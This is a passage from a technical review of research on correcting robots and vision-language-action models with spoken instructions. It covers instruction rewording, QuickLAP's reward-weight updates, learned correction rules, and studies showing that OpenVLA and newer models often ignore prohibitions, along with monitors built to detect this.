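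Jeong and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and trained a second model to find instruction wordings that work. A VLM described what the robot was doing in videos of each task. Another model wrote 16 variations of each sequence of descriptions, and the researchers ran the robot with them to see which led to the most successes. They then trained a small VLM to produce the best wordings from the camera images, updating the instruction as the scene changes. When a person took a cube out of the correct basket during a run, the new instruction led the robot to put it back, whereas the VLA alone put the cube in the wrong basket.

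Rewording can also make the robot less likely to finish its task. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained a predictor that estimates, from the first camera image and the instruction, how much rewording will improve the success rate. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot keeps the original instruction throughout the run.

They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which AnySafe also uses to set the size of its zones. They collected test cases in which rewording had lowered the success rate and sorted them by the predictor's mistaken estimates. With 19 such cases and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold would be the 18th-lowest estimate. The estimate for a new harmful case would then have at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching the threshold.

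| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases reworded anyway, simple threshold of zero | 39% | 61% |
| Harmful cases reworded anyway, calibrated threshold | 9% | 2% |
| Helpful cases reworded, simple threshold of zero | 70% | 100% |
| Helpful cases reworded, calibrated threshold | 68% | 99.6% |

The calibrated threshold prevented most of the harmful rewording and kept nearly all of the helpful rewording. The 10% limit holds only if new situations resemble those in the calibration data. The predictor also runs only once, at the start, so it can't account for a hand that enters the scene later. Rewording increased the time for each update from 68 to 274 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time it takes to say a sentence.

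Jeong and colleagues tested the method only on task instructions prepared in advance, some from existing test sets and some of their own. The method could perhaps sit between a user and a VLA and rephrase what the user says, but nobody corrected the robot by voice during a run.

### Which failures a sentence can repair

Rewording can only produce movements the VLA can already make. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by adding a small movement directly to the VLA's output. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the axis, direction, rough size and time window, and the software adds that movement to whatever the VLA does during those seconds. After that, the VLA continues by itself.

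After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, the correction raised the success rate for picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed every time, with or without the correction.

Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLAs in simulation by cause. The robot had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or too weakly in only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions. About half the failures came from misunderstanding where something was. For "the middle bowl", for example, the robot took the bowl in the middle of the camera picture instead of the middle one in the row. A push along an axis can't express "the other bowl", but a system like Hi Robot might handle that correction well. The kind of mistake therefore matters when choosing how to interpret a correction.

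The researchers wrote all the corrections, taking 40 to 80 seconds for each. That is fast enough for a robot that keeps missing a cup by the same few centimetres, but far too slow for one that is about to knock the cup over.

### Finished tasks and averted harm

These experiments mostly counted finished tasks. Kim and colleagues warn against taking a higher success rate as direct evidence of safety, because a robot can complete a task and still do something dangerous on the way. In the trail mix test, for example, a run could count as a success if the robot spilled less than a quarter of the scoop while adding the second ingredient. That rule is fair for trail mix but would be a poor one for hot soup, because a spill that small could still burn someone.

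Corrections can raise both the success rate and the amount of damage. Suppose each attempt to grasp an object succeeds half the time, and a person can tell the robot to try again up to twice. The chance of eventually succeeding rises from 50% to 87.5%, but the average number of failed attempts per task also rises, from 0.5 to 0.875. If each failed attempt scratches the table, the robot does more damage on average.

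A correction can prevent harm only if it arrives before the mistake. Shi and colleagues report that people sometimes told the robot to adjust its hand or the bag before it poured trail mix onto the table, but they did not count these cases separately. In the LILAC study's watering task, the autonomous policy knocked over the cup, while a LILAC user grasped it with the help of a correction. Neither paper reports how long the robot took to respond to a correction, which would be the most important measure for someone trying to prevent an accident.

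Following an instruction is sometimes a safety matter, as when a user in the Hi Robot tests mentioned an allergy to pickles. A version trained without the invented remarks sometimes included forbidden ingredients such as pickles, whereas the full system adapted to this kind of request. But the published score averages all the commands in a run, so a sandwich with one dangerous ingredient could still score well.

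A correction may also fail if it comes after the robot has started on the wrong task. *RoboThink* describes a test in which the robot received the corrected instruction after carrying out three short batches of movements. It then completed the right task in only 7% of runs. This rose to 91% when the robot retraced its movements before starting again. Retracing can't undo a spill, though, and the way back may be blocked if somebody has reached into the space.

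The most direct evidence about preventing damage comes from Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*. In their system, a person takes over the arm when it is about to fail, guides it through a better movement and explains the problem in a sentence. A VLM then writes a rule that combines a condition with a cost, in this form:

penalty = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction cost might grow as the hand approaches an obstacle, the task cost keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ balances the two. When the rule applies, the software predicts where each of several movements proposed by the VLA would lead and picks the one with the lowest penalty. QuickLAP, which combines speech with a push on the controls, also turns corrections into costs.

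Bahety and colleagues used a single correction to teach the robot to avoid the steam handle of a coffee machine. They then deliberately steered the arm towards the handle in ten new simulated scenes, and the learned rule triggered and prevented the collision every time. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. Every trial also contained the hazard, so the test couldn't show how often the rule would interrupt a harmless movement. Unlike most of the other results, it measures whether a correction prevented a bad outcome.

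### Corrections that last

The steam handle rule still applies after the person has left, but most spoken corrections are temporary. Corrections in LILAC end when the user presses the button. In Yell At Your Robot, a correction changes the current movement at once and, after retraining, has a lasting effect on the high-level policy.

A momentary correction is simple and easy to take back, but somebody has to be there to repeat it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) avoids this by turning each correction into a short rule or a piece of code, which a language model uses whenever it writes a new program for the robot. The system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) lets people stop the robot at any time and explain what it did wrong. It then rewrites the explanation in more general terms and stores it in a "skillbook". For example, an instruction to put the hand at certain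 coordinates to grab a handle might become "move to the door handle".

Deciding how far to generalise a correction is difficult. If someone says "slow down" as the robot lifts a full glass, they may mean this glass, every full container or every movement near the edge of the table. The gate in OopsieRecover addresses this by storing the conditions along with the rule. The software checks that a proposed rule's score was worse just before the person took over than during the correction, and that the rule would have triggered before each recorded takeover.

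In Bahety and colleagues' tests, the real robot completed an average of 61% of the task stages with three to six corrections per task, compared with 35% for the next-best method. But they acknowledge that a rule can pass both checks without being what the person meant. The rules also describe positions and shapes, so a robot could learn to keep its hand away from the steam handle without representing that it is hot. It might then hold a plastic bag just outside the learned distance.

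### When the robot learns a mistaken correction

If a wrong correction lasts only a few seconds, the person can notice the mistake and say something else. But a robot that has learned the correction can repeat the mistake weeks later, when a different person is standing next to the arm.

The correction needn't even have been wrong when somebody gave it. Kwon and colleagues wrote one for a robot that sometimes failed to put a mug in a microwave, telling it to move slightly forward and down for a fifth of a second. They then replayed it in all 50 simulated runs, including the 41 in which the robot had succeeded without help. The correction repaired five of the nine failures but spoiled eight of the successes:

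change in success rate = (5 − 8) ÷ 50 = −6 percentage points

Good advice for the failed runs therefore made the robot perform worse overall. A condition like the gate in OopsieRecover might have prevented this, if it could detect a coming failure in time.

Shi and colleagues point out that a policy trained on complete recordings of corrections may also learn to make the error before recovering from it, because the two always appear together. During data collection, their operators pressed one foot pedal for ordinary instructions and another for corrections. This let the researchers remove the movements just before each correction, but home users are unlikely to label their remarks this way.

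A bad lesson is easiest to remove when the robot stores it as a separate rule that someone can read and delete. Once the lesson has changed a model's parameters, it is much harder to isolate. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes simulated robots that learned from several scripted users, one of whom could be harmful. In that setting, learning from corrections reduced a simulated arm's task success from 92% to 60%.

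Whether one user's influence could be removed depended on how that user had corrected the robot. If the corrections had completely replaced the robot's actions, the researchers could undo them with a log of every training update in order. If the robot had blended the user's input with its own, as in shared control, none of the methods worked. The other users had corrected a robot already influenced by the harmful user, so their corrections carried traces of that influence. Spoken commands in Yell At Your Robot replace the high-level command entirely, which suggests the first case applies, but nobody seems to have tested this, and real users are less consistent than scripted ones.

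It would be better to catch the mistake before the robot learns it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) notes that earlier systems usually treat a correction as valid. It proposes treating a factual claim from the user as a hypothesis until the agent's observations support or contradict it. The paper concerns agents in text-based environments, so it doesn't show how well a robot with a camera could make that judgement.

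Checking a correction takes time, so a robot shouldn't look for evidence before obeying "stop". It could halt or slow down immediately and check the correction only when deciding whether to store it. The check matters most for corrections that loosen a rule, because a robot that wrongly learns "it's fine, the stove is off" may put a plastic bowl on a hot ring, whereas wrongly learning to avoid a harmless mug is just annoying. A designer could reasonably let anyone add a restriction by voice but require a second confirmation before the robot permanently drops one.

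## QuickLAP, which combines speech with a push on the controls

QuickLAP, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses what a person says to work out why they moved the controls, whereas LILAC used words to change what the joystick did. The person pushes a robot arm or turns a steering wheel while speaking. The software then adjusts the reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour, so that the robot needs less correcting later.

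### What a turn of the wheel can mean

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car approaching a construction zone. The driver turns the wheel and the car moves away from a traffic cone. This movement has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the driver wants the car to avoid cones, but the driver might instead want to change lane or, if there is a puddle on the other side, enjoy driving through it.

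"Stay away!" has a different weakness, because it shows that the driver wants more distance but not how much or from what. The turn of the wheel shows how much, and a more specific sentence such as "stay away from the cones" identifies the cones as the reason for the turn.

The ambiguity does no harm at the first cone, because the correction has already steered the car round it. But if the software learns from that correction to favour puddles rather than avoid cones, the car may still hit the next one.

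### Sentences that change a planner's costs

Earlier research had already turned sentences into changes in what a planner counts as good behaviour, without any push. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a neural network to add a term to the cost function of a robot arm:

total cost = task cost + basic cost + language cost

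The task cost is usually the distance to the goal, and the basic cost covers collisions and joint limits. The network produces the language cost from the sentence, an overhead picture of the table and the position of the robot's hand. It outputs a map of how costly each position is, a similar map for speed, and a mask that marks where the cost applies.

For "stay away from the bleach", the cost falls with distance from the bottle, the mask covers the whole table, and the planner keeps the new term permanently. For "go to the left of the bleach", the mask leaves only a path to that spot. The planner suspends its original goal until the hand has nearly reached the spot, then resumes it. The planner therefore also uses the mask to distinguish a lasting rule from a temporary detour.

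In simulation, the planner failed 6.4% of the time because it searched only for nearby improvements and could get stuck behind an object. One spoken-style correction fixed 81% of these failed plans, and a second raised the figure to 93%. Across all plans, success rose from 94% to 98% and then 99%. In these failures, the robot didn't reach its goal, rather than doing damage.

Sharma and colleagues also tested each type of instruction without giving the planner a goal in coordinates:

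| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Go faster or slower | 100% |
| Stay away from an object | 95% |
| Go above an object | 77% |
| Go to the left of an object | 45% |
| Go behind an object | 20% |

The instructions most useful for safety were among the easiest, probably because they don't require the network to draw a path. But the network first has to find the object. It had trained on scenes with only four objects, and on a real arm it handled four of ten new ones. It recognised a plate and a fork but not a screwdriver or a candle, and people might want a robot to avoid those two. When there were two identical objects, it drew a path to both.

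The training data also paired every "stay away" with the same kind of cost map, so the network could not learn from it the difference between keeping a little clear of a cup and keeping well clear of a flame. A person with a hand on the controls can easily show this difference.

### How the software learns from a push

QuickLAP builds on a method that Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues published in 2017 for learning a reward from physical corrections. The robot scores each possible path by a weighted sum:

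reward = *w*₁ × feature 1 + *w*₂ × feature 2 + …

A feature is something measurable about the path. The simulated car had up to six: speed, position in the lane, staying on the road, and distance from cones, puddles and other cars. Each feature is close to 1 in good situations and falls towards 0 in bad ones. A feature's weight is how much it matters to the person. The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights.

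When the person turns the wheel, the software compares the corrected path with the one the robot had planned. For each feature, it calculates

Δ = total on the corrected path − total on the planned path

It then needs a model of how people make corrections. QuickLAP assumes that a correction is more likely the more it improves the path by the person's own weights, and less likely the more effort it takes:

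probability of the correction ∝ exp(sum of *w* × Δ − λ × size of the correction²)

Here λ states how reluctant people are to make large corrections. The effort term doesn't contain the weights, so it drops out when the software looks for the weights that best explain the correction. If the push is the only evidence, the result is simple:

new weight = old weight + Δ ÷ Λ

Λ is the prior precision, and a higher value keeps the new weight closer to the old one. With Λ at 1, a push that improves a feature by 1 raises its weight by 1.

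The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this goes wrong. The driver steers away from a cone, and the car leaves the centre of its lane, clips a puddle and gets closer to another car.

| Feature | Δ | What the software learns from the push alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from cones | +1.0 | Cones matter more |
| Position in the lane | −0.4 | Staying in the centre of the lane matters less |
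| Distance from other cars | −0.3 | Other cars matter less |
| Distance from puddles | −0.2 | Puddles matter less |

Only the first lesson is right, and the third is dangerous. To miss the cone, the driver accepted being closer to the other car, but the software lowers the weight that keeps the two cars apart.

### Adding the sentence to the formula

QuickLAP makes two calls to a language model, which was GPT-4o in the experiments. Both calls include the driver's words and a list of how the push changed each feature. With this list, the model can interpret even an ambiguous command like "stay away!", because the list indicates that the car moved away from a cone.

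The first call marks each feature 1 if the driver was talking about it and 0 if not. A feature marked 1 gets a prior precision Λ of about 1, so its weight can change freely, while a feature marked 0 gets a precision of about a million, so its weight hardly moves. In the example, "Stay away from the cones" would therefore protect the other three weights from the accidental changes.

The second call estimates how far each weight should shift, μ, and outputs a confidence, *m*, between 0 and 1. The software converts the confidence into a variance, σ², which is large when the confidence is low:

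σ² = *k*² × (1 − *m*)² ÷ (*m* + a tiny constant)²

With *k* at 1, a confidence of 0.76 gives a variance of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.24 gives about 10.

The software treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change that the person wants. If *d* is the change in one weight, the best *d* is the one with the highest score:

score = *d* × Δ − Λ*d*² ÷ 2 − (μ − *d*)² ÷ 2σ²

The first term rewards agreement with the push, the second penalises moving away from the old weight, and the third penalises disagreement with the words. At the highest point the slope is zero:

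Δ − Λ*d* + (μ − *d*) ÷ σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and solving for *d* gives the QuickLAP update:

*d* = (σ²Δ + μ) ÷ (Λσ² + 1)

For a feature with a prior precision of 1, a push signal of 1 and a suggested shift of 0.5, a language variance of 0.1 raises the weight by (0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 1.1, or 0.55. Five-sixths of that increase comes from the words. If the variance is 10, the weight rises by (10 + 0.5) ÷ 11, or 0.95, nearly all of it from the push. The push alone would have raised the weight by 1, so the words make the increase smaller in the first case.

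The formula needs almost no computing and no training on recorded corrections. Its result is a handful of numbers, which an engineer could log and reset.

QuickLAP depends heavily on the confidence being realistic, though. As *m* approaches 1, the variance approaches zero and the push loses its influence, so a sentence the model misreads with full confidence would override the driver's push. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the shifts and confidences are reasonably accurate and leave checking this to future work.

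QuickLAP limits the damage by capping any suggested shift at five times the size of the push signal. Words therefore can't change a feature that the push left alone. Saying "stay away from the cones" without pushing the controls teaches the car nothing, so QuickLAP doesn't help a person who can't reach the controls.

A learned weight penalises driving close to a cone without forbidding it, so the car will still do it if every other path scores worse.

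### Results with simulated people

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose true weights they had chosen. To calculate the error, they scaled the learned and true weights to the same overall size and averaged the squared differences. The error therefore measures how well the robot has learned the relative importance of the features.

In the driving simulator, the simulated driver corrected the car four times in each run, with one of six sentences. One comparison method learned from the push alone. Another used the words only to select the relevant features and took the size of each change from the push.

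| Scene | Push alone | Push, with words selecting features | QuickLAP | QuickLAP's reduction against push alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

Averaged over all four scenes, the error fell by about 59%. The reduction of over 70% given in the paper's abstract holds only in the two simplest scenes. In a second simulation, an arm had to carry an object past an obstacle, and pulling it clear also moved it away from its goal. The error there fell by 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044.

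Selecting the relevant features helped little in the two busier driving scenes, so most of QuickLAP's advantage there came from the suggested shifts. Some of that advantage may come simply from taking larger steps, since a suggested shift can be up to five times the push signal, while the comparison methods moved each weight by roughly the push signal. QuickLAP's error after one correction was already lower than theirs after four. A push-only method with a larger step size would have been a useful comparison, though it would also have learned the accidental changes faster.

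Vague sentences still helped. "Be careful" reduced the average error from 0.51 to 0.28, and "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17. When the researchers left the list of feature changes out of the language model's input, the model couldn't identify what a warning such as "Careful!" referred to, and the error was much higher.

The researchers also tried a language-only version, in which the model could read the feature changes but the push didn't enter the formula. In simulation, it did about as well as the full system, with an error of 0.202 compared with 0.206 in the four-lane scene. On these results alone, a designer might leave the push out of the formula.

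### Twelve experts and fifteen non-experts

Twelve expert users were the first people to try QuickLAP. They corrected a simulated Franka arm using a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction, and spoke into a laptop's microphone while the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed their words. The full system and the language-only version again did about equally well, and both learned more accurate weights than the push-only method.

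The larger test used the driving simulator because controlling an arm takes a long time to learn. Fifteen non-experts each used a gaming steering wheel and pedals. They watched the driving style they were supposed to teach, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then watched what it had learned. They did this three times, with a different method and scene each time. The order varied between participants.

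The published version of the paper, which Abi Nader and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2026, gives the average results:

| | Push alone | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Preference rank, 3 is best | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understood and learned from me | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Worked with me | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
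| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either comparison method, and participants significantly preferred it to both. They also rated it significantly higher than the push-only method for how well it understood and worked with them. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant.

The error was about 21% lower than with the push alone, a much smaller improvement than in most of the simulations. With 15 participants, the true figure could be quite different. All of them were aiming for the same driving style, so the study doesn't show how well QuickLAP learns when people want different things.

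The ease-of-use score was based on two questions about whether the robot had needed only a few corrections and whether the person had to keep correcting it. It did not measure how hard it was to steer and talk at once. Participants also gave both kinds of feedback in all three conditions, even when the software ignored one of them, so the study could not have shown whether speaking adds to the workload. Even QuickLAP's score was in the lower half of the seven-point scale, so people seem to have felt that they were correcting the car a lot.

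### Why language alone did worse with real drivers

The researchers had written the simulated sentences with the features in mind. "Steer clear of the cone", for example, corresponds directly to the distance from cones. The non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", for which the car had no feature. Its lane feature measured how close the car was to the centre of any lane, so raising its weight might have kept the car in the wrong lane.

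In such cases, a well-calibrated model should output a low confidence, and the formula then relies mostly on the push. The language-only version had no other input to use, which probably explains why its error was no lower than the push-only method's. The full system did better than both because the drivers' words and movements tended to fail at different moments.

One driver said "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. In the worked example, this would make the push signal −1 instead of 1. The push alone would lower the weight by 1, so the car would learn to avoid the obstacle less. With a shift of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, QuickLAP would raise the weight by 0.36. But with a variance of 10, the weight would still fall by 0.86, so the words outweigh the push only if the model outputs a high enough confidence. Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP kept the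 car from learning the wrong lesson in this case, but they did not test contradictory corrections systematically.

Another driver pronounced "cone" as "coin". The language model interpreted the word as "cone" because there was a cone on the road and no coin. A system that accepted only fixed commands would have rejected the word.

The car cannot learn to prefer the right lane if none of its features can express this, whatever the confidence score. *QuickLAP* names the fixed list of features as a limitation, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses it by letting people change the list with a sentence. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first writes code for a new feature, the distance to the laptop. It may then widen this feature to cover all electronic devices and remove features that no longer matter,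 such as the distance to a bowl. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

All three kinds of edit seem necessary. In a simple grid world, an older method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing from the list, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

### How far the car travels before it has learned

Abi Nader and colleagues are unusual in reporting how long each step of a spoken correction took in their studies:

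| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Recording the words | about 1 |
| Turning speech into text | 1 to 2 |
| First call to the language model | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Second call to the language model | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Total | 2.8 to 6 |

A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers roughly 39 to 83 metres in that time. If the driver could only speak, the car would pass or hit the cone long before the software finished.

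With QuickLAP, the driver steers round the cone immediately and the system learns from the correction afterwards. This suits both inputs, because speech is slower than a push on the controls but less ambiguous. The delay still matters if the next hazard is close. Cones in a construction zone may be only a few metres apart, so the driver would have to steer round several before the new weights took effect.

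This problem does not appear in the simulations because the simulated car did not have to keep moving while it waited for the language model. A run covered about seven seconds of driving but took about a minute to compute. At the simulator's stated rate of 30 steps per second, the simulated driver's corrections began only 1.3 to 1.5 seconds apart, so in real traffic the driver would have started at least one more correction before the first had changed any weights.

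Abi Nader and colleagues reply that they had not optimised their code for speed. They expect smaller language models running in parallel and on-device speech recognition to bring the delay below a second. This is plausible for the processing. The second call is supposed to use the first one's output, but its published prompt doesn't include that output, so running both calls at once looks feasible. The driver still needs about a second to say the words, so the full latency is likely to stay above one second, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres.

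### Learning more from each correction

The timing of a correction also carries information, but QuickLAP doesn't use it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people gave a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Wang assumes that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse to the person until they stepped in. The method therefore trains a scoring function to rank each moment before the correction above the next one, and the corrected movement above the one it replaced.

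Comparisons from before the correction were best for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in one set of tests. Comparisons with the corrected movement were particularly good for working out what the person wanted the robot to do. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

A robot that could predict a correction might slow down before anyone touched it. But every run in the data ended in a correction, so the software only had to predict when the correction would come. The tests don't show how often the software would raise a false alarm when a person was happy with the robot. Wang also hasn't yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

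Another approach is for the robot to ask for clarification. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people showing a robot how to carry a cup may keep it upright every time but pass a laptop at widely varying distances. Either the distance doesn't matter to them or they were too busy with the cup to think about it. The software detects this variation and produces a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". In a study with a real robot arm, people who received these messages gave more informative demonstrations than people who had no guidance or only watched the robot.

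The robot can also choose which form of feedback to request. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot chooses among seven formats, including approval of an action, a correction, a ranking of two actions and a demonstration. It considers how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond, and it favours formats it has rarely tried. In tests, corrections taught the robot to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase with relatively little feedback, but someone had to supervise the robot constantly.

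Their method assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate, but the QuickLAP drivers' answers were not. Answering takes time, so the robot should ask before it starts a task or after it has stopped, not while it is heading for the vase.

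## Prohibitions that OpenVLA ignored, and how to enforce them

QuickLAP can turn "stay away from the cones" into a heavier weight on one feature because its designers gave it a list of features. A VLA has no such list, so its response to a prohibition such as "don't touch the pan" depends on what its network learned in training. Many safety corrections are prohibitions, so it matters whether VLAs follow them.

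*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tested prohibitions on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024. Most of the time, the simulated robot did what it had been told not to do.

### 95 forbidden tasks in 120 runs

The tests used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. All ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera picture which task the person wants. OpenVLA had trained on demonstrations of all ten. In each run, the software checked all ten goals at every step and recorded the first one that held for five steps. A run that reached no goal counted as a stall.

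With plain instructions, the robot completed its task in 78% of 352 runs and stalled in the rest. Srivastava and Aqlan then ran 120 trials with a prohibition, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of them (79%) and stalled in the other 25.

A robot that is switched off would satisfy every prohibition of this kind. The 25 stalls probably weren't obedience, because the robot stalled about as often when it was told to do the task. For 92 of the prohibitions, we can compare a plain run of the same task from the same starting position. The robot did the task 81 times when told to and 76 times when told not to, a difference that could easily be chance. An owner who tries a prohibition once therefore has about a one-in-five chance of seeing the arm fail at the task and concluding that it understood.

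| Wording of the prohibition | Forbidden task carried out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| "never" | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| "don't" | 12 of 20 | 60% |

"Never" and "don't" look somewhat safer, but with only 20 runs, the 60% for "don't" is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. The robot stalled in all the remaining runs, so the lower rates may only mean that those wordings made it clumsier.

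Srivastava and Aqlan also replaced the instruction during a run, which is closer to a live correction. In 285 runs where the new instruction named a different task with the same object, the robot followed it in 35%, stalled in 57% and completed a wrong task in 8%. The result depended heavily on the two tasks. The robot switched in all 24 runs for one pair and in none for another. Changes made later in a run also worked less often, which is a problem because people often notice a mistake only when the robot is well into it.

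### What "not" changes inside the model

OpenVLA splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 32 layers together with the camera picture. After each layer, every token has a list of 4,096 numbers. Srivastava and Aqlan trained simple classifiers, called probes, each to predict a single fact from these numbers. One probe detected whether the instruction contained "not", and another estimated which of the ten tasks the robot would carry out.

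Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the "not" probe was right every time at layer 4, 87% of the time at layer 16 and 76% at layer 28. So some information about the word lasts almost to the end of the network. Like "please", though, it hardly affects the goal. The goal probe assigned the task "put the bowl on the stove" a probability of at least 73% at every reported layer up to layer 28, whether the instruction was plain or had "please" or "not" in front. An instruction for a different task brought the probability down to 5% or less.

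A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Srivastava and Aqlan also tested what determines the movement. They gave the model the same picture with two different instructions, copied some of the numbers from one run into the other, and measured how far the first part of the movement shifted towards the other task.

| Numbers copied from | Shift at layer 8 | From layer 16 onwards |
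|---|---|---|
| The words of the instruction | 94% | 18% |
| The last token before the movement | 4% | 77% |

Between layers 12 and 16, the goal passes from the instruction words to the last token, from which the model starts to produce the movement. This affects attempts to correct a robot by editing the model's internal numbers. A fixed edit to the instruction words at layer 8 made the robot do another task in 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed edits and copying in new numbers only once failed in all 158 runs. The model produces each movement as several tokens, and it can still draw on the unedited instruction while producing the later ones. Copying in new numbers at every one of these tokens worked in 15 of 18 runs at layer 24. But all these edits replace one known task with another, and none of them rules out one task while allowing all others.

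The training data probably explains the failure. None of the ten training instructions contained a negation, so whenever the words for a task appeared, the demonstration showed the arm doing it. A model that ignored "not" would therefore have made no extra errors in training.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, suspect that a prohibition can lead models that control robot hands to grip the forbidden part, which is worse than ignoring the prohibition. The sentences used to train these models mention parts of an object only as places to grip, so "Grasp the handle but do not touch the body" may direct the fingers to the body of a mug. The best existing model touched the forbidden part in 57.9% of their tests.

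### Why failure detectors miss a forbidden task

Researchers have built many monitors that estimate whether a VLA is about to fail. A common kind measures entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over different movements. Another uses a probe trained to predict success. Both are suited to detecting when a robot is struggling with its task.

When a robot smoothly puts a forbidden bowl on the stove, the model assigns a high probability to each movement and the task is likely to succeed, so both detectors usually miss the violation. In Srivastava and Aqlan's tests, the success probe flagged 7% of the 95 forbidden runs. The entropy detector flagged 21%, only slightly more than the 19% of stalled runs it flagged.

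Their own monitor compares the goal probe's output with the set of permitted outcomes:

score = log(probability of the likeliest forbidden goal) − log(probability of the likeliest permitted goal)

If the probe gives 80% to putting the bowl on the stove and 5% to the most likely permitted task, the score is the natural logarithm of 16, or about 2.8. The alarm goes off when the score stays high for ten steps. Under prohibitions, this monitor flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but it also flagged all 25 stalls, so it did no better than an alarm that goes off whenever the instruction contains "not".

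The monitor was more useful when the instruction changed during the run. Given one run that followed the new instruction and one that didn't, both from the same pair of tasks, it ranked them correctly 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the success probe and 59% for entropy. At the chosen alarm level, the monitor caught 88% of the runs that didn't follow the instruction and raised a false alarm in 13% of those that did. A probe that had only the camera image and the instruction performed about as well, so an outside company could build such a monitor without access to the model's internals. However, these figures apply 60 steps after the instruction changed, when the robot may already have done the damage.

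### Whether newer models do better

The prohibition study tested only one model, on harmless tasks in one simulated scene. Each prohibition ruled out a whole task, so the study doesn't show what would happen with an instruction like "put the bowl on the stove, but keep away from the bottle". A model whose training data included negations might behave differently.

Srivastava and Aqlan cite three audits as evidence that VLAs make too little use of language: LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, both from 2025, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Fang, Feng and colleagues placed three VLAs in familiar scenes and gave them new but feasible tasks. The three were OpenVLA-OFT, which is a later version of OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5, which come from the company Physical Intelligence.

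| Model | Touched the right object | Did the new task | Did the old training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In these scenes, the robot had usually learned only one task, so the picture alone was enough to trigger it. When Fang and colleagues removed the object of the old task from one set of scenes, the average success rate at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. In LIBERO-Goal, however, the picture fits ten tasks, and the three models completed only 3% to 10% of them without an instruction. So in the scene that Srivastava and Aqlan used, a VLA depends on the words to select a task, and the problem is that "not" has no effect on the selection.

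Fang and colleagues' remedy runs the model with and without the sentence and exaggerates the difference:

movement = movement without the sentence + ω × (movement with it − movement without it)

Suppose the hand would move 2 centimetres towards the old object without the sentence and 1 centimetre with it. Setting ω to 1.5 multiplies that 1-centimetre reduction by 1.5, so the hand moves only half a centimetre. For π0.5, the best version of this method raised success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. But the method would probably backfire with a prohibition. If "do not put the bowl on the stove" draws the arm towards the stove, exaggerating the sentence's effect draws it there more strongly.

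Newer models also fail at negation without training for it. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that exclude something from a task, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exception.

| Model | Plain instructions | With an exception | With an exception, after NegaAlign |
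|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71% | 1% | 58% |
| π0 | 68% | 15% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 93% | 3% | 88% |

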